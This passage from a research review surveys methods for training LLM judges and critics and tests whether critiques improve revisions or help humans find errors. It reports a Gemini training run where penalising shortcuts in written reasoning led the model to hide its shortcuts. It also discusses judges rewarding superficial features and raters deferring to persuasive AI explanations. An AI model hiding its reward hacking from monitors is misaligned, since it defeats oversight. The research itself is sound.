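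They also used the judges for best-of-N selection on HumanEval+, a coding test. The policy solved 77.1% of the problems without selection. Choosing among eight answers with the outcome-only judge lowered this to 75.0%, while the critique-rewarded judge raised it to 86.0%. The system used only the judges' choices, not their critiques, so the training must have improved the choices themselves.

### EnGRICH: learning what a critique should mention

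In October 2026 Li and colleagues published EnGRICH. Like Wang and colleagues, they wanted to apply lessons from a small number of human critiques to pairs that have none. But MetaRM produces only a number, which doesn't show what the judge missed. EnGRICH instead uses a model that writes a rubric, a list of one to five points that a good critique of the two answers should mention. A separate verifier labels each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated.

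The rubric writer is given the question and both answers, but not the label. Before the judge's training starts, the rubric writer is trained on rubrics that a larger model derived from human critiques. The verifier is trained on labels from the same larger model. The judge then receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict plus half its keypoint score. This score, described in the previous section, runs from 0 to 1 and penalises misstated points more than omitted ones.

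Rewarding critiques as well as verdicts helps when all eight sampled verdicts are correct, because the judge would learn nothing from training on outcomes alone. If half the critiques score 1 and half score 0, the average total reward, including the reward for the verdict, is 1.25, and training makes the good critiques more likely and the poor ones less likely.

When all eight verdicts are wrong, there is no correct one to reward. EnGRICH then gives the judge one of its failed critiques, with the rubric and the verifier's labels, and asks it to try again without revealing the right answer or that the verdict was wrong. If the new verdict is correct, the new judgement replaces the old one. Training treats it as if the judge had written it without help, so that the judge will learn to find those points itself.

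The rubric writer also continues to learn. For pairs with human critiques, its reward depends on whether its rubrics rank the judge's critiques in the same order as the human-based rubric, after putting correct verdicts first. For all other pairs, its reward is higher when its rubrics score critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

Li and colleagues trained two base models with several methods and tested them on seven benchmarks. The training set had 60,000 pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques from HelpSteer3. The averages for the reduced versions of EnGRICH are calculated from the published scores.

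| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome-only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Reward from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| Reward from Wang and colleagues | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |
| EnGRICH without the critique reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| EnGRICH without second attempts | 68.26 | 69.29 |
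| EnGRICH with critique supervision only on the 12,000 pairs | 67.19 | 67.36 |
| EnGRICH with a fixed rubric writer | 66.24 | 66.68 |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training by about three points on both models. Removing the critique reward lowered the score by more than two points, and removing second attempts lowered it by about one. The critique reward also improved the reasons given for verdicts. On HelpSteer3, 17% of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts had a critique that largely missed the reasons humans gave, compared with 26% without the reward.

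When the rubric writer stopped learning once the judge's training began, almost all the improvement in verdicts disappeared, and the Gemma judge did worse than with outcome-only training. Human critiques were therefore not enough. The rubric writer also needed further training, which relied only on preference labels for 80% of the pairs.

A rubric writer rewarded for separating correct from incorrect verdicts could learn to list whatever predicts the label, including superficial features. Its instructions forbid naming a winner, but it can still choose points that favour one answer. The team had GPT-5.5 judge whether the rubrics' points were factually correct, and by this measure the rubrics improved during training. But the check didn't measure whether the points were important or what the rubrics left out.

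In a test of usefulness, each judge picked two of eight sampled answers and wrote a critique, which a language model then used to revise the answers. EnGRICH led to larger gains than outcome-only training or the two earlier methods on mathematics, coding and open-ended questions, with both revising models. But the gains were measured against a single direct answer, so they include the benefit of choosing among eight. The judges could also pick different pairs, so a judge that picked better answers would have an advantage even if its critiques were no better.

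The team also trained Qwen3-4B policies with the Gemma judges:

| Judge | IFEval (following instructions) | AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before policy training | 84.84 | 39.63 | 15.24 |
| Outcome-only | 83.73 | 40.54 | 19.19 |
| Reward from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* | 83.55 | 40.21 | 18.87 |
| Reward from Wang and colleagues | 84.10 | 40.43 | 19.74 |
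| EnGRICH | 87.06 | 42.80 | 21.43 |

EnGRICH was the only method that improved all three scores. The leads over outcome-only training are two to three points, again without error bars.

### Why the earlier methods gained so little

In this comparison, the two earlier methods of rewarding reasons did about as well as outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B and slightly worse on Gemma. Both had clearly beaten outcome-only training in experiments by the teams that developed them.

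Having less data partly explains the results of the method from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. The method needs human reasons for every pair, so it could use only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs, while outcome-only training used them all. It matched outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B with a fifth of the data, which could be evidence for the method. Testing this would require running outcome-only training on the same 12,000 pairs, a comparison that Li and colleagues do not include.

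The method from Wang and colleagues used all 60,000 pairs, so data can't explain its result. What MetaRM learns from HelpSteer3 may not transfer well to other material. The additional pairs included mathematics, safety and creative writing, and if MetaRM misjudges critiques in those areas, it adds noise to the reward. The poor results with a fixed rubric writer fit this explanation, since that writer also learned only from HelpSteer3.

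Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite, that HelpSteer3 critiques transfer well enough by themselves. They based this partly on a test in which adding the other data to MetaRM's training lowered the average from 64.8% to 63.3%. But the corrected value for the first average is 63.4%, so the difference is only 0.1 percentage points, and the test gives little reason to prefer either approach.

Another difference is that Wang and colleagues started from models trained to reason at length, whereas Li and colleagues used Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off and trained only small add-on weights. A judge that can't check a calculation may gain little from being rewarded for noticing errors in it. Finally, Li and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves, and developers usually tune their own method more carefully than competing ones. No other team has repeated the comparison.

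### Does the critique drive the verdict?

A judge can be rewarded for producing a correct verdict and a matching critique in the same output without using the critique's reasons to reach the verdict. It could choose on superficial grounds and separately learn what a good critique of such answers looks like. Its reasons would then be sound but would not explain its choice, and a policy could still exploit the superficial preference.

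*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that a judge rewarded only for its reasons began giving verdicts that were inconsistent with them. Rewarding the verdict as well stopped this, but agreement between critique and verdict doesn't prove that the verdict depends on the critique.

A training run at Google shows the danger of optimising written reasoning, though it involved a policy rather than a reward model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. That drop therefore overstated how much the behaviour had improved. Rewarding a judge for matching human reasons is a different pressure, so it may not have the same effect.

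Some evidence suggests that critiques influence judgements. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, reward models scored very differently depending on which model had written the critiques, so the scores must have depended on the text. But the reward models did not write those critiques themselves, and the team had trained them to read critiques. The second attempts in EnGRICH are more relevant, because the judge writes its own critique and sometimes changes its verdict after learning which points it missed. However, Li and colleagues did not compare this with asking for a second judgement without that feedback, which would also change some verdicts by chance.

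A direct test of whether a judge's verdict depends on its critique would alter the critique, keep the question and answers the same, and have the judge complete the verdict from there. If reversing the critique's main claim rarely changes the verdict, the verdict depends little on the critique. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran this kind of test on language models answering multiple-choice questions, by cutting their reasoning short or inserting mistakes. How much the answers depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. The main experiments on rewarding critiques include no such test. They show that the reward can improve critiques, verdicts and policies, but not whether the verdicts improved because the judge relied on better reasons.

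## Revision tests: does acting on a critique improve the answer?

In a revision test, a model rewrites the answer given the critique, and the experimenters check whether the new version is better. This measures a critique's usefulness more directly than comparing it with the reference reasons, because a critique can name every fault the annotators named without showing how to fix them.

### A draft, a critique and a second draft

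In a revision test, a policy writes an answer, a critic writes a critique of it, a reviser (usually the policy itself) rewrites the answer, and a checker compares the two versions. The checker can be a simple program if the question has a known answer, but for essays and advice it is usually another language model.

Since a second attempt alone can improve an answer, the experiment needs a control in which the reviser gets no critique. It should also include a baseline that generates three answers and chooses one, because this takes about as much compute as a draft, a critique and a revision. The EnGRICH revision test lacked this baseline.

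The number of right answers that revision makes wrong also matters. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right at the start. After reading the critiques, the reviser fixes 12 of the 40 wrong answers (30%) and breaks 6 of the 60 right ones (10%), a net gain of 6 points. If the same reviser fixes 8 and breaks 5 without a critique, the critiques added only 3 of those points. If each answer has an independent 60% chance of being right, a majority vote over three fresh answers would be right about 65% of the time, almost matching the 66% reached with critiques.

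In general, if $a$ is the share of answers that start out right, $f$ the share of wrong answers fixed and $b$ the share of right answers broken, then

$$\text{net gain} = (1-a)f - ab,$$

which is zero when $a = f/(f+b)$. With the rates above, the break-even point is 75%. The same critic that lifts a policy from 60% to 66% would drag a policy down from 90% to 84%, because few wrong answers remain to be fixed and many right ones can be spoiled. A critic that helps one policy may therefore harm a better one, even if its critiques are just as good.

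### Critique benchmarks from 2024 and 2025

Early benchmarks show how much revision can worsen answers. *CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou et al., 2024) collected about 3,800 answers from eight language models to questions in mathematics, common sense, symbolic reasoning, coding and simple algorithmic tasks. About half of the answers (48.4%) were right. Each tested model critiqued an answer and then revised it.

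With worked examples in the prompt, only four of 15 models became more accurate by revising their answers, and average accuracy fell to 46.5%. When the models revised only the answers known to be wrong, all of them improved and the average rose to 55.1%. If the revisions were otherwise the same in both settings, then out of every 100 answers the models corrected about 7 wrong ones and made about 9 right ones wrong. Most of them would have done better if they could reliably tell which answers were already right.

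Some models would also have done better to ignore the original answer. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the benchmark's questions right when it answered from scratch, but only 51% when it corrected an existing answer. Even when it had to revise only the wrong answers, 61% of all the answers ended up right.

*CRITICEVAL* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also graded the text of the critiques. GPT-4 scored each critique from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a reference critique that human experts had checked and corrected, and that counted as an 8. Lan and colleagues report that critiques with higher scores consistently led to better revisions. Corrections were scored separately, and the models differed much less on them. GPT-3.5 scored 5.2 for its critiques and GPT-4 Turbo 7.8, but their corrections scored 7.6 and 7.7. The correction scores cover only five of the nine tasks.

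Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, objected that CriticBench judges a critique only by its verdict on whether the answer is right. They had people grade a set of its critiques. The verdict was correct for 81.3% of them, but only 68% of those critiques were of high quality, compared with 78% of the critiques with a wrong verdict. Wang and colleagues found the opposite, perhaps because they checked critiques against comments that supported the labelled answer, whereas a person can give credit for finding a real mistake in a solution whose final answer is right.

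In RealCritic, a benchmark by Tang and colleagues, a model writes a critique and a corrected solution together, and the critique's score depends only on whether the corrected solution is right. The benchmark has 2,093 solutions to problems from eight datasets. About half of these solutions are already right, so a model that changes nothing scores about 50%. Tang and colleagues also had each model critique its own solutions.

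| Model | Answering directly | After critiquing its own answer | Correcting other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

Every model improved on the 50% baseline when correcting other models' work, but four of the six would have got more questions right by answering directly. Many reports of successful correction omit this comparison. When the models critiqued their own answers, five of the six got worse. Most fixed fewer than 5% of their wrong answers, and on some datasets they changed more than 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

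OpenAI's o1-mini, an early model trained to reason at length, was the exception, but most of its improvement came from two datasets on which its direct answers were oddly poor. On one of them, College Math, it scored 20.1% directly and 44.1% after self-critique, while the other five models scored between 40% and 46% without any critique. o1-mini is strong in mathematics and unlikely to be half as good as Llama 3.1 at college problems, so its second attempt may have fixed something simpler than reasoning, such as the format of the answer. On two sets of science questions, its accuracy fell by 23 and 28 points after self-critique.

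These models are all from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's leading models. The break-even problem remains, though, because policies have improved along with critics and leave fewer errors to fix.

### Choosing compared with critiquing

A developer can use a judge to choose among several answers or to improve one. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two uses with the same judges. Its benchmark, JETTS, covers mathematics, coding and instruction following. It tests ten judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters on answers from eight language models.

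In the choosing test, called reranking, a model writes ten answers and the judge picks one. One of the ten is the model's default answer, which it writes by taking the most probable token at every step. The score is

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{default}}}{p_{\text{perfect}} - p_{\text{default}}},$$

where each $p$ is the average performance of the default answers, of the judge's picks, or of the picks a perfect judge would make. If the default answers are right 60% of the time and a perfect judge would reach 80%, a judge with an $h$ of 0.17 reaches about 63%. A negative score means that the judge's picks are worse than the default answers.

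In the critique test, the judge grades and critiques the model's default answer, and the model revises it. This repeats for up to nine rounds, and then the judge picks one of the versions. Zhou and colleagues divide the performance of the chosen versions by the same judge's reranking performance and, separately, by the performance of the default answers. They report the smaller ratio, so a value above 1 would mean that critiquing beats both reranking and the default answers.

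| Judge | Reranking score | Refinement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 |

None of the six judges that can write critiques reached 1. The order in the last column is nearly the reverse of the order in the middle one, which seems to show that the best judges write the worst critiques, but most of that pattern could come from how the ratio works.

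Suppose the default answers are right 60% of the time. A good judge reaches 66% by reranking and 63% by critiquing, so its smaller ratio is 63/66, or 0.95. A poor judge reaches 55% by reranking and 59.5% by critiquing, so its smaller ratio is 59.5/60, or 0.99. The good judge's critiques lead to better answers, but its ratio is lower because they are measured against its own higher reranking score. The leaderboard therefore can't show whether accurate judges write more useful critiques.

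It does support the narrower conclusion that these judges were more useful for choosing between answers than for critiquing them, or else not useful at all. Critiquing did not clearly beat both reranking and the default answers on any dataset. The comparison was also slightly unfair to critiquing, because revision often stopped after a few rounds and left the judge fewer than ten versions to choose from. For Llama 3.1 8B, which revised the most, the judge's final pick was most often the original answer.

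Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 revisions to find out why. Some judges gave high grades to wrong answers because they were easy to follow, so their critiques did not prompt the model to look for the error. Others criticized minor style issues in fully correct answers, and the model sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one in response.

JETTS also shows that judges with similar scores on RewardBench, an older benchmark, can differ widely in how well they choose among answers. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Skywork-Critic differ by only about 4 points on RewardBench, but their reranking scores are 0.039 and 0.177. All ten answers in JETTS come from one model, which removes many of the stylistic clues that help a weak judge on RewardBench. In mathematics, even the larger judges seldom beat a simple majority vote, and they do so mainly when the model writing the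 answers is fairly weak.

### Do accurate judges write more useful critiques?

*CompassJudger-2* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares two judges, both 7-billion-parameter models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each judge wrote critiques for three policies, which then revised their answers to open-ended questions. The scores below are averages over three chat tests.

| Policy | Before revision | With RISE-Judge's critiques | With CompassJudger-2's critiques |
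|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.4 | 35.5 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3 | 48.2 | 52.3 |
| InternLM3 8B | 58.6 | 56.9 | 59.5 |

CompassJudger-2 helped all three policies, while RISE-Judge made two of them worse. CompassJudger-2 was also the more accurate judge, but the size of its lead depends on the benchmark. It scored 91.0% against RISE-Judge's 88.2% on RewardBench, and 73.9% against 72.6% on RMB. On JudgeBench, which has harder questions, it scored 63.1% against 40.5%. A developer who looked only at RewardBench and RMB would have expected the two judges' critiques to be about equally useful.

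Accuracy may not be the reason for the difference, however. Zhang and colleagues mixed general instruction data into CompassJudger-2's training, and it remained a good all-round language model, whereas RISE-Judge did not. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, RISE-Judge scored 44.2%, compared with 74.5% for CompassJudger-2 and 73.2% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model. Training a model narrowly on judging could leave it able to pick the better answer but poor at writing advice. The experiment also didn't test revision without a critique, so CompassJudger-2's gains of one to three points may come partly from having a second attempt. A second attempt wouldn't explain the gap between the two judges, since the same models revised the answers for both.

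Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics on the results of revision, using a method they call RCO. For each critique, the policy wrote five revisions, and a large Qwen model compared each one with the original answer, in both orders. The critique's reward was the share of comparisons that its revisions won, with ties counting as half. Yu and colleagues also trained baseline critics on the same Qwen model's preferences between the critiques themselves, without any revision.

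People then compared the RCO version of Llama-3-8B with three other critics on 200 answers. Each entry is the percentage of comparisons that RCO won minus the percentage it lost.

| Other critic | RCO's lead on critiques | RCO's lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untrained | +31.0 | +22.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferences between critiques | +8.5 | +20.5 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained | +50.5 | +19.5 |

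People liked the preference-trained model's critiques almost as much as RCO's, and the 70-billion-parameter model's far less. But RCO's lead on the revisions was about the same against all three models. With 200 answers, each lead has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 12 points, so the differences in the first column are real, but any in the second are too small to detect. The critiques that people preferred did not produce better revisions. Yu and colleagues found that the preference-trained model tended to analyse an answer at length and give vague advice, while RCO gave steps that the reviser could carry out. People also agreed less about critiques (about 61% of the time) than about revisions (about 77%), which is another reason to be careful with ratings of critiques alone.

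RCO training also made the critics better at picking the better of two answers. It raised RewardBench accuracy for all five starting models by between 4 and 8 points, although none had been trained to compare answers. Llama-3-8B rose from 69.7% to 77.6%. Learning to give advice that works seems to have taught the critics something about what makes an answer good. They may also have picked up some of the Qwen model's preferences, since it supplied the reward, but the preference-trained critics learned from the same Qwen model, and two of those five lost accuracy, with Llama-3-8B falling to 65.6%.

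The accuracy of the model that supplied the reward made little difference above 70%. Yu and colleagues repeated the training of Llama-3-8B with six different models comparing the revisions. Five of these had RewardBench accuracies from 70% to 90%, and they produced critics whose revisions beat the original in 83% to 85% of comparisons. The sixth, with an accuracy of 54%, produced a critic that reached 77.5%, barely above the 75.8% of the untrained one. The pattern resembles the plateau in the PPO experiments. The least accurate of the five was Llama-3-8B itself, so a critic can learn to give useful advice from its own comparisons.

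### Judging an answer and helping to fix it

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, separate two abilities a critic needs. Discriminability is telling right answers from wrong ones, and helpfulness is giving feedback that lets the reviser fix a wrong answer. They trained the critic while keeping the reviser fixed, working mainly on mathematics with Qwen2.5 models.

In the first experiments, the critic was rewarded only for the outcome of the revision. When the reward was 1 for a correct revision and 0 otherwise, the critic became too cautious. It learned to leave answers alone, which protected the right ones but fixed few of the wrong ones. When the reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer right and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, the critic became too aggressive. It fixed more answers but also spoiled more. Each reward made the critic better at recognising either right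 answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other, so a critic can raise its reward without learning to tell the two apart.

Critique-RL therefore has two stages. In the first, the critic receives a reward only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. In the second, the main reward is for a correct revision, but the critic still receives 0.2 for a correct judgement. A penalty also keeps the critic close to the first-stage model so that it doesn't lose its ability to judge.

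| Critic (3 billion parameters) | MATH: judgement | MATH: revised answers | AQuA: judgement | AQuA: revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | – | 36.9 | – | 50.0 |
| Trained on examples of critiques | 66.5 | 44.2 | 62.0 | 46.5 |
| First stage only | 78.7 | 45.9 | 68.2 | 54.7 |
| Second stage only | 79.7 | 47.6 | 66.5 | 53.9 |
| Both stages | 82.8 | 48.6 | 69.9 | 56.7 |

The third row gives unusually direct evidence on whether more accurate judgements make critiques more useful, because the first stage rewards only the judgement. On MATH, this stage raised the accuracy of the judgements by 12 points but improved the revised answers by less than 2. On AQuA, which is multiple-choice, judgements improved by 6 points and revised answers by 8. The critic trained only on examples had left the policy doing worse on AQuA than it did with no critic, so much of the benefit there may have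 come from no longer making right answers wrong. Better judgement therefore helps by an amount that depends on the task, and training on the revisions helps further.

The larger critic, with 7 billion parameters, raised accuracy on MATH from 45.7% to 58.4%. Xi and colleagues also told the revisers exactly which answers were wrong, so that only the quality of the advice mattered. Every method improved, and Critique-RL stayed ahead. With equal compute and majority voting for both approaches, a set number of draft-critique-revision sequences also beat three times as many direct answers. That is stronger evidence than most studies offer, although the team had specifically trained the reviser to follow critiques, which many deployed models may not do reliably.

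### Critics trained for a particular reviser

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, from August 2026, compares three rewards for an 8-billion-parameter critic on tasks without an answer key, such as essays and reports. The rewards for critique quality and outcome gain work as described at the start. The third, TAIScore, combines them. A judge reads the prompt, draft, critique and revision together, and gives a score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the reviser followed the critique, and whether that weakness improved. The critic therefore gets little reward when an essay improves for unrelated reasons.

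The study has controls that many others lack. Qwen3-8B revised the same drafts using different kinds of feedback. The drafts were written for WritingBench, a writing test, and averaged 72.3 points.

| Feedback | Gain | Gain beyond revising without a critique |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | – |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 | 0.04 |
| A TAIScore critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 | −0.42 |
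| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120b | 1.49 | 0.52 |
| Critic trained for critique quality | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| Critic trained for outcome gain | 2.11 | 1.14 |
| Critic trained with TAIScore | 2.78 | 1.81 |

About two thirds of the improvement with the untrained 120-billion-parameter critic would have happened without any critique, compared with about one third for the TAIScore critic. Critiques meant for other drafts did worse than no critique, so the benefit must come from comments specific to the draft being revised. The reward for critique quality did worst of the three rewards, which agrees with the human comparisons of RCO. The critic trained with it still beat the much larger untrained one.

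A separate experiment varied the sizes of the critic and the reviser. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter critic with one of 32 or 70 billion raised the rated quality of the critiques in all five comparisons, but the revised text improved by at most 0.15 on a ten-point scale. Giving the same draft and critique to a larger reviser improved the text by a further 0.31 to 0.56.

One pair of critiques, of a martial-arts story built around calligraphy, shows how better-rated advice can fail. The smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger part, and the reviser made most of those changes. The larger critic proposed redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue together. Its critique scored higher for quality (9.0 against 8.3), but the reviser managed only isolated pieces of the plan and scored 3.5 for following the advice,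 compared with 8.75 for the smaller critic's suggestions. The larger critic's advice may well have been good for the story, but it was more than the 8-billion-parameter reviser could carry out.

It therefore helps to train a critic with the model it will advise. The study also used critiques to train the policy, by applying DPO to pairs in which the revision was better than the draft. Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score rose by 3.6 points with a critic trained for it, and by 2.8 and 2.3 points with critics trained for a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Llama model. Alternating between critic and policy updates raised the gain to 4.4 points, presumably because advice that suits the original policy is less suitable for the improved one.

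### Leaked answers, strong revisers and automatic judges

A critic can also help by solving the problem itself and putting the solution in its critique for the reviser to copy. The test then measures the critic's skill at mathematics more than at finding faults. This could explain part of the results in RCO, where most of the revisers were old Llama 2 models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, critiques by the untrained Llama-3-70B raised accuracy from 42% to 76%, more than those of any RCO critic, even though people liked its critiques least. RealCritic has the same weakness because one model writes both the critique and the correction. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and checked the outputs to discourage models from starting afresh, but a model can still work out the answer first, without showing it, and then write a critique to fit.

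A critique that leaks a replacement answer is fine if the goal is only a better answer, but it reveals little about whether the critic can expose errors. To test that, it is better to remove any solution from the critique before the reviser sees it.

When the reviser is strong, a weak critic can look useful or harmful, depending on whether the revisions are compared with the original answers or with revisions made without a critique. In the RCO experiments, when Llama-3-70B revised its own answers without a critique, GPT-4 preferred the revision in 87.5% of comparisons. Critiques from the five untrained critics lowered that figure to between 71% and 83%, while critiques from the five RCO-trained critics raised it to between 89% and 94%. For Llama-2-7B, the weakest reviser, critiques from every untrained critic led to better results than no critique.

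Those figures also show that an automatic judge can easily overrate revisions. Averaged over all revisers, GPT-4 preferred second drafts written without a critique to the first drafts 73% of the time, so a critic has not helped if revisions based on its critiques win only 70% of comparisons. Some of that preference reflects real improvement, but some may come from a bias toward longer text, since revision often adds length.

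gpt-oss-120b was the judge that supplied the TAIScore rewards. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the same revisions, the two models agreed on 78% of the pairs that both ranked, but they could still share a bias. The study's blind comparison by three people on 50 writing prompts is a better check. They preferred the policy trained with the TAIScore critic over the original policy by 42 prompts to 3, and over the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b's critiques by 35 to 7. The sample is small, but margins that wide are unlikely to be due to chance.

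## Studies with people: do model critiques help humans find errors?

In a revision test, a language model reads the critique and might have fixed the answer without it. Many critiques are instead meant for a person who must rate an answer, or approve it for use, without being able to check all of it. If raters miss a flaw, they will reward answers that contain it, and a reward model trained on their ratings will learn to do the same. A critique that points out the flaw can prevent this, because confirming a specific error usually takes less work than finding it.

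A critique helps a person find an error only if the person can confirm it. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of a valid critique. It defines a critique as a claim about an answer plus a "witness", meaning evidence such as a counterexample or a failing test. The critique is valid if a particular verifier, working within a fixed budget, checks the evidence and upholds the claim. The same critique of a proof could therefore be valid for a mathematician with an hour to check it but not for a student with five minutes.

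People can also accept a critique without checking it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI and so add nothing. Experiments with people therefore need to include wrong critiques as well as right ones.

### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind at OpenAI. The task was to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. In one example, the story takes place in the video game Minecraft, but the summary describes only a medieval kingdom, so a helpful critique is that the summary should mention the game. The team trained language models to imitate people at writing summaries, judging whether a summary has a flaw, writing critiques, judging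 whether a critique is helpful, and revising summaries.

Labellers then listed as many flaws as they could find in summaries of longer texts. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques by the best model, sorted by how helpful the model rated them, which they could adopt or edit. The assisted labellers found about 50% more flaws, mostly minor omissions, though they also found more serious ones. With assistance, labellers found a flaw in 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and gave them an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, down from 5.6.

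Labellers may have accepted false critiques from the model, since they edited only 15.3% of those they used, so a longer list of flaws isn't necessarily a better evaluation. To check, the team had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73% of unassisted labellers', so the extra critiques were about as reliable as the rest. The planted flaws are the best evidence in the study, because the right answer did not depend on what the labellers believed.

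Labellers also found more flaws when they were shown more critiques. In an earlier version, they found an average of 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. All three groups took about six minutes.

Saunders and colleagues compared five models of different capability and found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to fault. The share of summaries in which labellers found nothing wrong rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. The best model's critiques were still helpful less often than those written by people. The trend with size was less consistent on four artificial tasks, including addition and logic puzzles.

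The models also revised their own summaries. Revising with a critique seemed to work better than revising without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Small models gained little either way. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best took roughly as much compute and worked about as well as revising with the selected critiques. Making eight revisions without critiques and keeping the best may have worked even better. So the critiques helped people more clearly than they helped the model that wrote them.

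### Generator-discriminator-critique gaps

A model may be able to tell that an answer is poor without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities: generating answers (G), discriminating between good and poor ones (D), and critiquing them (C). They put all three on one scale by using each to choose between two summaries written by the same model.

| Ability | How the summary is picked |
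|---|---|
| Generator (G) | At random |
| Discriminator (D) | The model estimates the probability that each summary has a flaw, and the lower one wins |
| Critique (C) | The model writes a critique of each, a person judges whether it is valid and how severe the fault is, and the summary with the lesser fault wins |

One measure of success is how often labellers prefer the picked summary to a random one of the two, counting ties as half. Random picking scores 50%. A perfect picker scores 75%, because half the time the random summary is the better one and the result is a tie. The gaps are the differences between these scores:

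$$\text{GD} = D - G, \qquad \text{GC} = C - G, \qquad \text{CD} = D - C.$$

If the discriminator scores 62% and the critiques score 57%, the GD gap is 12 points, the GC gap is 7 and the CD gap is 5. A positive CD gap suggests that the model detects problems that its critiques don't convey to a person.

The GD and GC gaps were positive except where a model could not do the task at all. The CD gap was also positive for summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but the gap between their ability to detect flaws and their ability to describe them stayed about the same. On the artificial tasks, the CD gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and reading comprehension.

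The measured CD gap can be biased in either direction. A person checks each critique, which helps the critique score because the model can suggest a fault it is unsure about and let the person decide. The discriminator has no such help, which may explain the negative gaps. But the discriminator may also recognise the style of a labeller whose summaries tend to be poor. It would then choose well without detecting any flaw, and no critique could explain its choice. A reward model that relies on length or layout would have a CD gap for the same reason.

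People made better choices when they saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, but they still did worse than the discriminator. Without a person's help, the model got better at picking honest summaries over misleading ones when it generated more critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score. It never did as well this way as when it directly estimated whether a summary had a flaw.

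### CriticGPT and bugs in code

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), also from OpenAI, tested critiques of code. The critic, CriticGPT, was a GPT-4 model that quoted parts of a program and commented on what was wrong with each.

Most of the training data came from what the team called tampering, in which contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Contractors then rated several critiques of each altered program from 1 to 7 on whether they caught the bug, missed other serious problems, raised trivial points (nitpicks) or described problems that did not exist. They also gave each critique an overall rating.

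The team tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural ones, which ChatGPT had made and an earlier rater had noticed. The inserted bugs were usually more severe and harder for people to catch. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience wrote their own critiques, spending about 50 minutes on each.

On inserted bugs, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more than the contractors, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time. On natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' in 62.8% of comparisons and to ChatGPT's in 62.7%. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews and gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, so better-qualified reviewers might have beaten the models.

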